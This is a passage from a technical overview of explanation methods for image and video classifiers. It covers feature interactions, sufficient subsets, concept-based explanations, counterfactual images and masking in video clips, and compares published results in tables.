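| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Any | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages distinguish the "all" and "any" models, which had identical Shapley values. A positive interaction means that each region contributes more when the other is present, and a negative one means that the regions can replace each other. The "three" model's average is zero because two opposite effects cancel.

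Deng and colleagues found that many kinds of trained networks have strong interactions when very few or nearly all other regions are visible, and weak ones in between. They attribute this to a noisier training signal for the interactions in between, because there are far more contexts of intermediate size. Some of the weakness may also come from averaging over these contexts, since positive and negative interactions can cancel more often. In either case, LIME's default copies, which show about half of the regions, are poorly suited to detecting interactions.

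### Too many combinations

An image with 200 regions has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Measuring each pair once, with nothing else visible, takes 20,101 model runs.

We could also add a term for each pair to the surrogate and estimate these terms from a sample of masked copies. This improves the fit, but only modestly if many regions act together. In the "all" and "any" models with k regions, on copies that show each region with probability 1/2, the best possible R² rises from k/(2^k − 1) to

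R² = [ k + k(k − 1)/2 ] / (2^k − 1)

For five regions, this is 0.48 instead of 0.16. For ten, it is 0.05 instead of 0.01.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the calculation of the Faithful Shapley Interaction, a surrogate of this kind that uses weights derived from the Shapley value. For d features, existing software builds a table with 2^d rows and 2^d columns. Kim and Lee noticed that part of the formula depends only on how many features are in each set, which lets them replace the table with two running counts. Their program was up to 280 times faster than a basic implementation, used up to 290 times less memory, and handled 20 features in under ten seconds.

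These savings apply only to the arithmetic done after the model runs. TT-FSI still needs the model's output for all 2^d masked copies of the input, where d is the number of regions. That means more than a million outputs for 20 regions, and it is impossible for 200.

### MoXI's greedy search

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, avoid most combinations by building up a single set of patches. Their method, MoXI, first shows the model each patch alone and keeps the one with the highest output. It then tries every remaining patch together with that one, keeps the best, and continues in the same way. The gain from adding patch b to the current set S is

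f(S ∪ {b}) − f(S) = [ f(b) − f(none) ] + I(S, b)

where I treats S as one region. A patch that repeats the evidence in S has a large negative interaction, so MoXI passes over it. In the aquarium, MoXI picks one goldfish and then the bowl, because another fish would add nothing.

Ranking all 200 regions takes 20,100 model runs, but finding the first five takes only 990. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI with a small vision transformer on images that the model classified correctly when given the whole image. Given only the 4% of patches that MoXI chose, the model still classified 90% of the images correctly. With the same number of patches, accuracy was 25% when Shapley values were used to choose them and 2% when Grad-CAM was used. In a picture of a duck, MoXI chose part of the sea as well as the duck.

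The test favours MoXI because it directly maximises the output the test measures. The gap is still evidence that the patches with the highest Shapley values don't make the best set, probably because many of them show the same thing.

MoXI does badly if a model needs several patches together. Suppose an image has 200 patches and the model outputs 1 only when five particular ones are visible. Every patch alone gives 0, so MoXI chooses at random until it has four of the five.

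### H-Sets and second derivatives

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions between individual pixel values using the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how much the output's response to one pixel changes when another pixel changes. It is 1 for f = x₁x₂ and 0 for f = x₁ + x₂. Piecewise-linear ReLU units have no useful second derivative, so *H-Sets* replaces them with a smooth approximation for this step.

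H-Sets divides the image into segments with SAM and starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score. It adds the pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds 0.5, then continues from the added pixels until the set reaches a size limit (2,000 values for ImageNet). It repeats this in other segments until there are five sets. It scores each set by adding up gradients along the path from a baseline to the image, in the direction of the set's pixels.

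Mehrotra and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and fills the gaps with noisy estimates. Higher scores are better. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

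H-Sets also had the best scores on CUB, a set of bird photographs, but Integrated Gradients, which doesn't consider interactions, was only 0.02 to 0.05 worse. The H-Sets maps were also sparser, partly because of the size limit. Five sets of 2,000 values cover at most 7% of a 224 × 224 colour image.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the interactions. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high Integrated Gradients scores lowered the ImageNet results to between 0.17 and 0.32. Changing the threshold for the second derivative from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed them. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the starting point matters more than which pixels interact. A more informative comparison would keep the segments and starting pixels but fill the sets with nearby pixels instead of interacting ones.

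H-Sets keeps only positive second derivatives at the original image, so it would miss the interchangeable regions in a smooth "any" model, where these derivatives are zero or negative. Mehrotra and colleagues describe its scores as Harsanyi dividends, but their formula adds up absolute effects without the alternating signs, so a set can get a high score from the separate effects of its pixels.

H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients. It also doesn't yet work with vision transformers. In one encouraging test, it marked an artificial patch that a digit classifier had learned to use as a shortcut, even though SAM's segments tend to follow objects.

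### One number per pair also loses information

A complete list of interactions is hard to read. Fifty regions form 1,225 pairs, and there is no obvious way to show them on a heat map because each score belongs to two regions. Showing only the ten strongest pairs leaves out most of the list, much as showing only the top five regions does. The reader also has to keep track of each interaction's sign and context.

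Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that scalar interaction scores are inadequate. Their example is a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Hidden inputs get random values. If one input is hidden, the other two reveal nothing about the output, so the only interaction is among all three. Some interaction scores give every pair zero and miss this effect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, which looks like a pairwise effect that doesn't exist.

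The paper concludes that one signed number per pair can't separate what a feature contributes uniquely, what it duplicates, and what it adds only in combination. It notes that the theorem covers one model and isn't a universal impossibility result, but the argument extends to models whose interactions all involve three or more features.

They propose recording how much a feature improves the prediction in different contexts. Its unique part is the smallest gain in any context. Its redundant part is the gain from the empty input minus the smallest gain, and its synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain from the empty input. They also record the largest positive and largest negative interaction of each pair over all contexts. For the constructed five-region models, with the gain measured as a rise in the output, the values are:

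| Model | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest positive interaction | Largest negative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The three numbers per region don't distinguish "all" from "three", so they also lose information. The two numbers per pair distinguish all three models and would be a sensible minimum for reporting an interaction.

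Finding the smallest and largest gains requires searching many contexts, and a sample may miss the ones that produce them. Aghilar and colleagues had to sample contexts for chest X-rays divided into 196 patches. Their maps had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM's, 0.269 against 0.332, and pointed to the marked abnormality equally well.

### Finding sufficient subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, dispense with scores and look for small sets of regions that are enough for the prediction. The user chooses a threshold τ, such as a probability of 0.8 for the label. A sufficient subset keeps the output at or above τ when the fill covers everything else. The search has three steps:

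1. Start with the full image and try hiding each visible region in turn. Hide the one whose removal leaves the highest output. Repeat until nothing is visible, and keep a record of the order.
2. Start with the empty image and bring the regions back in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden. Stop when the output reaches τ. The visible regions are a sufficient subset.
3. Cover that subset permanently and repeat the search with the remaining regions. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

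Finding the first subset takes up to 1,275 runs with 50 regions and up to 20,100 with 200. The runs within each round of hiding are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once.

Searching backwards, by starting with the full image and hiding patches one at a time, avoids the problem that makes MoXI fail. If a model needs five particular patches out of 200, hiding one of them drops the output from 1 to 0, while hiding any other patch leaves it at 1. The search hides the 195 irrelevant patches first, so it finds exactly the five that the model needs.

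It also separates the "all" and "any" models:

| Model with five regions | Sufficient subsets found |
|---|---|
| All | One subset with all five regions |
| Any | Five subsets with one region each |
| Three | One subset with three regions |

Carter and colleagues prove more general versions of the first two rows. If a model takes the maximum of several separate detectors, the search finds one subset for each detector. If it takes the minimum, the search finds a single subset containing everything the detectors need.

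The search works less well in the last row. Any three regions are enough for the "three" model, so there are ten sufficient subsets of that size. The search finds only one because it doesn't allow overlaps, and the two remaining regions can't reach the threshold. The result looks the same as for a model that needs those particular three regions. Hiding one of them in the full image would distinguish the two models with a single run, because the "three" model's output would stay at 1.

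### Multiple subsets, size and fill

Having several sufficient subsets is informative when they don't overlap. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate sets of words, each enough for a network to predict a high aroma rating.

The number of subsets also depends on the threshold τ. In the aquarium example, where one fish gives 0.6 and the bowl adds 0.3, τ = 0.5 produces three subsets of one goldfish each, none of which includes the bowl. Raising τ to 0.8 produces a single subset containing one fish and the bowl. A developer should try more than one threshold before concluding that a region is irrelevant.

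Carter and colleagues' search guarantees that no single region can be dropped from a subset without the output falling below τ, but not that the subset is the smallest possible. In a constructed example with τ = 0.8, the output is 0.9 with region A alone, 0.5 with A and either B or C, and 0.95 with B and C. The search hides A first and returns {B, C}, although A alone would have been enough. It then finds A as its second subset.

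A subset is sufficient only for the particular fill used to replace the rest of the input. Carter and colleagues prefer the mean value of each feature, because in their tests it changed predictions about as much as values sampled from the data, whereas zeros changed them more. But the network may respond to the fill instead of the patches' content, as when a prediction changed from flatworm to crossword puzzle. Retesting each subset with a second fill takes one more run per subset, and a subset that fails this test is weak evidence about the original image.

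### Choosing between groups, interactions and subsets

Sum-of-Parts suits a developer who can still choose the model and needs each prediction to be an exact sum of visible evidence. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the task. On MultiRC, a reading test, the error rate rose only from 0.318 to 0.366, a much smaller increase than on photographs.

Interaction scores work well for questions about two regions the developer can already name, such as whether a watermark matters more when the horse is visible. Measuring the interaction once with everything else hidden and once with everything else visible takes eight model runs. It makes little sense to score thousands of pairs in the hope that something stands out.

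Of the three, sufficient subsets are the best for identifying which evidence is enough for a fixed model to predict a label. They are particularly useful for finding shortcuts, because a cue that is enough by itself forms a small subset, even if the rest of the image would also be enough. An additive attribution could hide the watermark repeated twelve times, but with sufficient subsets it would appear as twelve subsets of one region each.

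## Explaining with concepts and altered images

A sufficient subset can show that a patch of skin is enough for the label "melanoma", but not whether the network responded to the patch's colour, shape or texture. Concept explanations try to identify the relevant property from the network's internal activity. A more direct method is to alter the image realistically until the prediction changes.

### Finding concepts in a network's activity

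The middle layers of a network represent an image as a coarse grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called activations. We can treat the list at one position as a vector h. A concept is usually a direction v in the same space, and the dot product h·v measures how strongly the concept is present at that position.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes the main ways to find such directions without labelled examples. ACE cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations. ICE and CRAFT break the activations into nonnegative components, which often correspond to parts of objects. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, and MCD gives each concept several directions instead of one.

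A newer method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few features chosen out of thousands:

u = ReLU(Wh + b), with h ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K

Most of the values uₖ are zero for any given h. To find out what feature k represents, a person looks at the images that activate it most strongly and tries to name what they share.

Scoring concepts is easy at the last layer of a network, where the score for a class (before conversion to a probability) is a weighted sum w·h. Concept k then contributes uₖ × (w·vₖ). Suppose h = 3v₁ + 2v₂ + r, where r is the part that the concepts don't describe. If w·v₁ = 1.2, w·v₂ = −0.4 and w·r = 0.5, the concepts contribute 3.6 and −0.8. The class score is 3.3, which includes 0.5 from r that can't be attributed to either concept.

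We can locate a concept by computing uₖ at every position of the grid. CRAFT enlarges this grid to the size of the image, so its concept maps are coarse for the same reason as Grad-CAM's heat maps.

For concepts taken from earlier layers, the rest of the network isn't a weighted sum, so a concept's contribution has no simple formula. Researchers usually estimate it from gradients or by removing the concept.

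### An exact sum by design

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the leftover part and the estimate by changing the model. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained network and passes only the rebuilt activations to the next layer, so whatever the concepts don't describe can no longer affect the prediction.

The network itself consists of B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and no bias, and its output is

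(ŵ·x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

Here cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. When B is greater than 1, the output shrinks if the input points in a different direction from the weights. For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights ŵ × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1). Stacking such layers multiplies their weight matrices, which still gives a weighted sum. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and the pixels' contributions to a concept add up exactly to its activation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also leave biases out of the autoencoder, since a bias would add an amount that belongs to no concept.

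The weights depend on the input, however, so removing one concept changes what the others contribute. In a constructed example with B = 2, a unit receives two concepts with activations 3 and 4 and weights 0.8 and 0.6. The plain weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.61 and each concept contributes 2.30. Removing the first concept lowers the output by 3.17, to 1.44, although that concept contributed only 2.30. The contributions therefore satisfy completeness but don't predict the effect of removing a concept.

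### What FaCT gains and costs

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT by adding autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 features to B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the B-cos networks. Like Sum-of-Parts, FaCT explains a new model, not the classifier a developer may already be using.

The features are shared between classes, which helps to explain mistakes. In one example, the model labelled a picture of basketball as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both class scores, and each class also had a concept of its own. A heat map of the players and the ball wouldn't show this overlap.

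Naming the concepts is less reliable than computing their contributions, which can be exact even when a label is wrong. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic labelling tool on the same six concepts and chose the best of its top three suggestions. They still ended up with "rugby" for the people in shirts and "flexible" for the limbs.

They also tested whether the contributions identify important concepts, by deleting concepts in descending order of contribution. The class score and overall accuracy fell faster than with orders based on gradients or sensitivity analysis. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. These concepts may partly make up for the missing biases, in which case they do little to explain any particular picture. FaCT still did better than the other methods when those concepts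 were protected from deletion.

The FaCT paper used DINOv2, a separately trained vision model, to measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. It averaged DINOv2's features over the area marked by the concept's map and compared the averages across images. It then subtracted the similarity obtained with random maps, which was 0.40 for images from a single class but almost zero for images from all classes. Without this correction, methods that look for concepts within one class would have a large advantage. The final score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the individual channels of a B-cos network. The score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, but it agreed fairly well with people's ratings.

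Those ratings came from 38 volunteers, who saw the ten images that most activated each concept and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts and 60 B-cos channels, half from early layers and half from late ones. For each FaCT concept, some participants saw pixel maps and others did not.

Participants rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels. Adding the maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and a few low-level patterns gained much more, such as an upward curve (2.5 points) and a background (3 points). Some of the increase may be chance, because the detailed comparison covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps, and concepts selected for a low rating tend to score higher the next time. Participants also didn't have to predict anything about the model, so the study shows that they saw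 a pattern in the images but not that they understood how the model used it.

### ConEx starts from words

FaCT finds features first and leaves people to name them. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start with the names and look for matching directions in an existing network:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron.
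2. A segmentation model outlines each attribute in the photographs. ConEx drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's images or fail a test of how well the outlines cover the object.
3. For each remaining attribute, ConEx averages the network's activations over 100 segments that show it and subtracts the average over 100 segments that show other attributes. The difference is the concept's direction.
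4. In a new image, ConEx marks where the activations point in that direction. It multiplies this map by a relevance map, which traces the class score back through the layers.

The final heat map adds up the concepts' maps, weighted by

w = [ p(image) − p(image without the concept) ] / p(image)

where p is the probability of the class. If zeroing the area around a beak lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, to give a constructed example, the beak's weight is 0.33. As in other removal tests, the network may respond to the zeroed area itself, and duplicate concepts can both get a weight of zero.

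On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 out of 100 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion. The next-best method, IIA, scored 58.0 and 9.5. The lead is small, and ConEx has an advantage on deletion because it sets its weights by deleting parts of the image. In a separate comparison, using Grad-CAM as the relevance map within ConEx raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7, so the concepts seem to improve the maps. ConEx can make these maps only for convolutional networks, although it can also find concept directions in vision transformers.

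In the user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They did this for ConEx, ACE and MCD on five ImageNet classes:

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

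ConEx's lead is statistically significant on both measures. This test is stricter than a rating, but it measures whether people can tell concepts apart, not whether the network uses them. ConEx should do well on it because its concepts start as phrases that people would use.

The list of attributes is also the method's main weakness. Elisha and colleagues suggest that coherent, human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations, but that would be a drawback for anyone checking whether a model relies on such correlations. A language model is unlikely to list a hospital tag or a photographer's watermark as an attribute of a class, and the coverage test favours parts of the object.

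### When concept scores don't add up to the output

Kumar and Ahuja measured how well concept explanations reproduce a network's output. Their test, SURF, does the sum that a reader would naturally do, multiplying the strength of each concept in the image by its importance for class i:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (strength of concept k)

It compares the result with the network's output using the average absolute error of the class scores and the probability error. The probability error is half the total absolute difference between the predicted probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, the probability error is 0.3.

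Earlier tests had used the concepts to rebuild the activations and then run the network's own last layer on them. They ignored the importance scores, so they couldn't detect wrong ones. Kumar and Ahuja demonstrated this with a perfect explanation, copied from the weights of the last layer, which they then made progressively more random. The probability errors were:

| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
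|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's own test | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's own test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ConceptSHAP's test trains an extra network to rebuild the activations, and it rated the random explanation far above the perfect one.

They then applied SURF to seven methods, using a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes and five concepts per class. The last row is the fully random explanation from the previous test:

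| Method | Class score error | Probability error | Same top label as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the methods had larger class score errors than random concepts. ICE and CRAFT still usually gave the right top label, so checking only the label would have missed most of the error. On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's sum differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

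Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class. These concepts describe images of other classes poorly, but SURF checks the scores for all classes. Adding more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off.

The test is somewhat harsh on methods whose importances were never meant as multipliers. CRAFT's importance measures how much the output varies with a concept, not how much the concept adds to the output, so a wrong scale could produce large errors even if the concepts are good. I think the results show convincingly that readers can't add up these scores to get the prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts are wrong. SURF also works only at the last layer, so it can't check explanations based on earlier layers.

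### Concepts interact too

If a network recognises a bird only when it detects both a beak and a wing, a sum of separate scores can't fully reproduce its output, whether the scores are for regions or concepts.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how often this matters for features in language models. They used LIME's procedure with features in place of regions. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed 384 random subsets of them, one subset at a time, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged and running the remaining layers each time. They then fitted a sum of individual feature effects to the results from 256 subsets and tested it on the other 128.

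Their measure is the share of the variation in the output that the sum fails to reproduce on the held-out subsets:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the sum) / (variance of the output)

It equals 1 − R², so 0 means that the features' effects simply add up.

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact, with 1,000 prompts for each. At one fairly late layer per model, the median unexplained share was between 0.015 and 0.082, so the sums worked well. At the earliest layers tested, it was between 0.11 and 0.32, probably because more of the network's computation comes after an early layer, so the features have more chances to affect each other.

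The choice of features also mattered. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 features into 16 new directions that spanned the same space and had the same total. The unexplained share was higher for the mixed directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, rising from 0.022 to 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that suitable units reduce interactions, though they don't eliminate them.

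Sums of individual effects did much worse when features were added instead of removed. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that other researchers had used to steer Llama-3.1 8B towards better exam answers, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions. The individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, compared with 39% for a model that also included pairs of features.

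These figures come from text and may not carry over to images. They also can't be compared directly with the R² values for superpixels, because removing a feature from the activations is a gentler change than blacking out part of an image. The same test could be run on FaCT to measure how well its exact contributions predict the effect of removing concepts.

### Changing the picture until the label changes

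A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that the model gives it a different label. The aim is to find the smallest realistic change that does this. If the change doesn't have to be realistic, the smallest one is usually faint noise that changes the label without helping a person understand the model's decision.

A generative model supplies the realism. It contains a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into an image. The program first finds a z that reproduces the original image x, then adjusts it to minimise

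(classifier's error on G(z) for the new label) + λ × (difference between G(z) and x)

The setting λ controls how strongly the program penalises large changes. With a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, the program can instead add some noise to the original image and then remove it, nudging the image towards the new label at each step. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes.

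Suppose a network labels a photograph "goldfinch", and we ask for an altered version that it would label "house finch". If the altered bird has red plumage instead of yellow but the same outline and markings, and the label changes, the change in colour was enough to change the label. A heat map would probably highlight the plumage whether the network used its colour or its markings. Altered images can also show that a network uses shape, size or properties of the whole picture, such as the sepia tone that makes a photograph look "retro".

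They handle duplicates well, too. To get rid of the label "goldfish" in the aquarium picture, a generator has to change all three fish.

### The generator's own habits

The generator has learned what usually occurs together, and may change more than the network requires. Suppose it gives the finch red plumage and also puts a bird feeder behind it, because most of the house finches in its training data were at feeders. To separate the two changes, we can undo each one and run the classifier again. The outputs in this constructed example are:

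| Plumage | Background | Probability of "house finch" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Branch | 0.05 |
| Red | Branch | 0.62 |
| Yellow | Feeder | 0.10 |
| Red | Feeder | 0.91 |

Red plumage alone is enough to produce the new label. Adding the feeder raises the score by only 0.05 for a yellow bird but by 0.29 for a red one, so the two changes interact. Someone who saw only the final image might have attributed the new label to the feeder.

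Generators also fail to draw some things. One trained on ordinary X-rays may never add a rare hospital tag, and may erase an existing tag when it reproduces the image. If none of the altered images involve the tag, that is no evidence that the classifier ignores it. When an edit is large, a diffusion model may also add a new object, as it can in inpainting.

Two checks catch many of these faults. The first is to run the classifier on the generator's copy of the original image before any edit is made. If the label changes at this stage, the intended edit did not cause it. The second is to make the visible change in other photographs with ordinary editing software and count how many labels change. If painting the plumage red by hand never changes the label, the generator probably altered something less visible as well.

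Researchers commonly judge altered images by the share that get the new label, the size of the change and how realistic the result looks. The picture with the feeder would score well on all three. A more demanding test would be to train a network on a planted cue, as in the tests of heat maps, and check whether the generator changes that cue and little else.

### Concepts or altered images

A concept explanation can list many influences on one prediction, including those that support a competing label. It needs access to the network's activations, and FaCT needs a different network. Concept explanations also assume that each direction stands for one thing that a person can recognise. Testing them involves checking whether the scores reproduce the output, whether deleting concepts has the expected effect, and whether people give the concepts the right names.

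An altered image supports a narrower claim, that this change led to this label, and one run of the classifier confirms it. Finding such a change is faster with access to the classifier's gradients, but a program can also use only the classifier's outputs, by trying many edits and keeping those that produce the label. The developer has to trust the image generator to propose the relevant change, and finding one change that produces the label doesn't rule out others.

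Concepts and altered images work well together because a concept suggests what to alter. In one FaCT example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". A developer can't work out from that figure whether the model would still recognise a green bus, but can test this by repainting the bus in a few photographs and running the model on them.

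## Explaining a video clip

A video classifier takes a short stack of frames and returns a probability for each label, usually an action such as "playing flute". LIME can be applied to video almost unchanged, but every step has new problems because objects move and neighbouring frames look nearly the same.

### Regions that extend through time

*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey et al., 2024) describes three ways to divide a clip. The first is a 3D grid of blocks, each covering a square of the picture for several frames. The second uses supervoxels, which are superpixels extended through time. SLIC can make them by grouping pixels by colour, position and frame. The third divides only the first frame into regions, then tracks them through the clip using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames.

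Blocks stay still while objects move through them. In a constructed example, a small ball crosses a 224-pixel-wide picture in 16 frames, moving 14 pixels per frame. In an 8 × 8 grid, it spends two frames in each of eight cells. If the ball being visible in any one of these cells is enough to produce the model's output, each of them gets an eighth of the credit. If the blocks span the whole clip, the heat map also colours each of these cells in the 14 frames when the ball is elsewhere.

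Supervoxels can follow a slow object. A fast object may not overlap its own position in the previous frame, so it can break into several supervoxels, while a plain wall forms a single supervoxel for the entire clip. SLIC also needs a setting for how many pixels of distance one frame counts as, and the supervoxels' shapes depend on it.

Optical flow would keep the ball in one region, but an object that isn't in the first frame wouldn't get its own region. In an example from Gaya-Morey and colleagues, a person enters late and ends up inside a large region that began as something else. Camera cuts cause the same problem. These regions also span all the frames, so each gets a single score, which can't show when the region mattered. Starting new regions every four frames would reduce both problems, but a 16-frame clip would have four times as many regions.

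Grad-CAM doesn't require choosing regions, but its map can be even coarser in time than in space. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2019) points out that C3D, an early video network, reduces 16 frames to 2 by its last convolutional layer. Each cell of the map therefore covers eight frames.

### The number of regions and the query budget

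An 8 × 8 grid has 64 cells. If each cell can be visible or hidden separately in each of 16 frames, the clip has 1,024 regions. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list the usual budgets as 1,000 masked copies for LIME on images, 2,048 plus the number of features for Kernel SHAP, and 4,000 or 8,000 for RISE. LIME's regression has one unknown per region plus the constant, so these budgets go less far as the blocks get shorter:

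| Division of the clip | Regions | Copies per unknown, 1,000 runs | Copies per unknown, 8,000 runs | Pairs of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 16 frames | 64 | 15.4 | 123 | 2,016 |
| Blocks of 4 frames | 256 | 3.9 | 31 | 32,640 |
| Single frames | 1,024 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 523,776 |

With 1,024 regions and 1,000 copies, LIME has more unknowns than data points. Without the ridge term, it could fit every output exactly in infinitely many ways, so R² on those copies would be uninformative. Even with 8,000 copies, LIME without the ridge term would reach an average R² of 0.13 on pure noise. Shapley values are also hard to estimate, because each random order takes 1,023 runs besides those for the empty and full clips, so 8,000 runs cover only seven orders.

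In 2019, Hartley and colleagues measured how the number of masked copies affects LIME's explanations of video clips. They divided 16-frame clips into SLIC supervoxels and compared the top region from 500 copies with the one from 1,000. The two matched for 62% of the clips, compared with 77% and 81% for two image networks. The image regions came from Quickshift, so the added time dimension may not account for the whole difference.

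To address this, they added up the absolute pixel gradients inside each supervoxel, which took 0.13 seconds per clip, compared with 1.0 seconds for LIME with only 50 copies. The best gradient version chose the same top region as LIME with 1,000 copies in 33% of clips, about as often as LIME with 75 to 100 copies did. But that version used Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

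### Masking can break or invent motion

Suppose a hand pushes a cup to the right by 10 pixels per frame, and we hide frames 5 to 8. If we replace them with black frames, the cup vanishes and reappears 50 pixels further on. If we repeat frame 4 instead, the cup stands still and then jumps 50 pixels in one step. Averaging the neighbouring frames produces two faint cups. Blurring the frames hides the cup's details but may leave its movement visible. A network that has learned to recognise pushing could respond differently to each version, although all four hide the same frames.

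Hiding small regions independently is worse. With 1,024 single-frame regions, each cell has a 50% chance of switching between visible and hidden from one frame to the next. A randomly masked copy therefore contains about 480 sudden changes that are not in the original clip.

Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, compared five fills for missing frames by how much they changed the model's class probabilities. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Here are four of the fills, with the values multiplied by 10,000:

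| Fill for a missing frame | MC3-18 on UCF101 | V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier visible frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Mean of the visible frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |

UCF101 contains 101 kinds of human action, many of which are recognizable from a single frame. Something-Something v2 defines its 174 classes by what a hand does to an object, so one frame usually isn't enough to identify the class. This may be why every fill disturbed the model more on Something-Something v2, although the two columns also come from different networks.

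A small change in the output doesn't prove that a fill is neutral. Replacing a frame with a copy of the previous one may change the output little because the two frames contain almost the same evidence.

### Six removal methods compared

Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six explanation methods to video and tested them on three action classifiers, TimeSformer, TANet and TPN. They took 30 clips each from UCF101, Kinetics 400 (YouTube videos of 400 actions) and ETRI-Activity3D (daily activities filmed with fixed cameras), choosing only clips that all three networks classified correctly.

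LIME and Kernel SHAP each had about 200 SLIC supervoxels and 1,000 masked copies. RISE had the same number of copies and 196 grid blocks. All the methods blurred hidden regions and softened their edges, because black fills had added so much noise that the networks failed whichever region was hidden. These are the averages over the three networks:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point inside the box around the person |
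|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.781 | 30% |
| RISE | 0.208 | 0.720 | 36% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.225 | 0.716 | 28% |
| Hide one supervoxel at a time | 0.294 | 0.670 | 36% |
| Hide one sliding block at a time | 0.339 | 0.601 | 40% |
| Show one supervoxel at a time | 0.445 | 0.528 | 26% |

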